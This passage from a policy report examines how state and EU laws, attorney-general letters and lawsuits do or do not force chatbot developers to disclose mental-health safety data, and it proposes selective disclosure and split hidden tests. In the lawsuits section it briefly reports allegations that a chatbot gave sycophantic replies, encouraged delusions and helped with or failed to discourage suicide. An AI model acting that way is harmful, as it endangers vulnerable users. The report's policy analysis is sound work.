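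Under SB 243 as enacted, a company may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the company must publish details of the protocol online. From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they have for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office must post the data on its website.

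The first reports will therefore give referral counts for 2026, but these can't show how many people the chatbot missed. In this invented example, two companies would report the same number of referrals.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a risk of suicide | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Crisis referrals issued | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Referrals in conversations with a risk | 850,000 | 400,000 |
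| Share of at-risk conversations with no referral | 15% | 60% |

To tell the two apart, the office would need to know how many conversations involved a risk and how many referrals were false alarms. SB 243 requires companies to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't prescribe a common method. Earlier drafts of the bill would also have made companies submit to regular third-party audits and count how often a chatbot itself raised suicide with a user, but legislators removed both requirements.

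New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and referring users to crisis services. Mills Rodrigo notes that the law lacks California's reporting requirements. Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee have banned AI systems designed for mental-health treatment, but these bans don't cover general chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in US state legislatures this year, 16 of which became law.

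California's other AI transparency law, SB 53, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model, including a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of control. Suicides in separate conversations would not count as a single incident, however many there were. A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 even if its system card contains no mental-health scores.

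The EU AI Act could reach further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It lists risks to public mental health only as examples of further risks to consider. A developer that judged such a risk to be systemic would have to test for it and send the results to the European Commission's AI Office, but would have to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

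| Law | Mental-health data it produces | Use beside a system card |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Annual count of crisis referrals; description of protocols | Shows how active a safeguard is, not how often replies fail |
| New York, companion law | None | None |
| California, SB 53 | None required | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Test results, if the developer treats mental health as a systemic risk; reports of serious incidents | Possibly a direct comparison, but mainly for the regulator |

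None of these laws requires a developer to publish how often its chatbot responds badly to users at risk. Only SB 243 is certain to produce regular public figures, and those will cover the part of the product that OpenAI and Anthropic usually switch off when testing their models.

### Attorneys general and lawsuits

State officials have asked for more than these laws require. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers about sycophantic and delusional replies. They asked the companies to let independent auditors test systems before release and publish their findings without company approval. The letter isn't binding, but an attorney general who isn't satisfied with a company's response can sue.

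Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

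These cases could reveal more than any of the statutes, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. The states' claim concerns how OpenAI presented ChatGPT, so the relevant documents would include those showing what the company knew at the time, including any internal failure rates it left out of its system cards. But the public may not see them, because courts often keep commercial material confidential and the parties can settle before presenting the evidence in open court.

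Lawsuits may also discourage voluntary disclosure. The Raine family's complaint quotes scores that OpenAI itself had published, and the family would have had less to quote if the company had published nothing. Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal sensitivity and competition limit what AI companies share with one another about suicide prevention. When the Partnership on AI convened more than 50 people to discuss the subject in March 2026, they could use what they heard but could not attribute it without consent. A legal duty to publish would reduce this problem because the most open company would no longer be the only one exposed.

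### The developers' case for limited disclosure

Developers have good reasons to withhold some material. Conversations about suicide are among the most private that people have, and removing a name may not protect someone who has described their town, job and illness. Some test prompts are questions about methods of self-harm. Once a test is public, a developer can train a model on it, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect only that training.

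The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outside assessors can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise, but only "where appropriate". If the developer decides when outside assessment is appropriate, it can keep assessors away from its weakest results.

Government institutes tend to favour more openness. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's quality and repeat it where feasible. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, the Canadian position includes "selective disclosure", which means withholding sensitive datasets to prevent misuse and keep them out of training data.

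Selective disclosure deals with most of the developers' objections, because most of the details readers lack are not sensitive. OpenAI could publish the number of conversations in each test, their typical length, the share in each risk category and the accuracy of its automated judge without publishing any messages. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the researchers whose study found three psychiatrists disagreeing want developers to disclose their reliability figures and the frameworks they test with. Neither disclosure would expose a user or help anyone find a method of self-harm.

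Privacy is also a weak reason for withholding aggregate figures. OpenAI has already published the estimated share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, and its researchers have reported self-harm violations per 100,000 replies. Publishing the same figures for each new model would reveal no more about any individual.

The worry about training on test items is harder to address, but testers in other fields partly do so by hiding the test data from developers. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a US government programme that does this with models developers volunteer. Its first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet help with mental health. Hidden tests also require trust, since outsiders can't judge whether the questions are fair.

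A developer could publish part of a test and leave the rest with an outside body. OpenAI has already published a mental-health test, MentalHealthBench. If the test is split at random, a model should score about the same on both parts. A score of 95 per cent on 500 public conversations and 80 per cent on 500 hidden ones would be much too large a difference to be chance, and would strongly suggest that the model had learned the public part.
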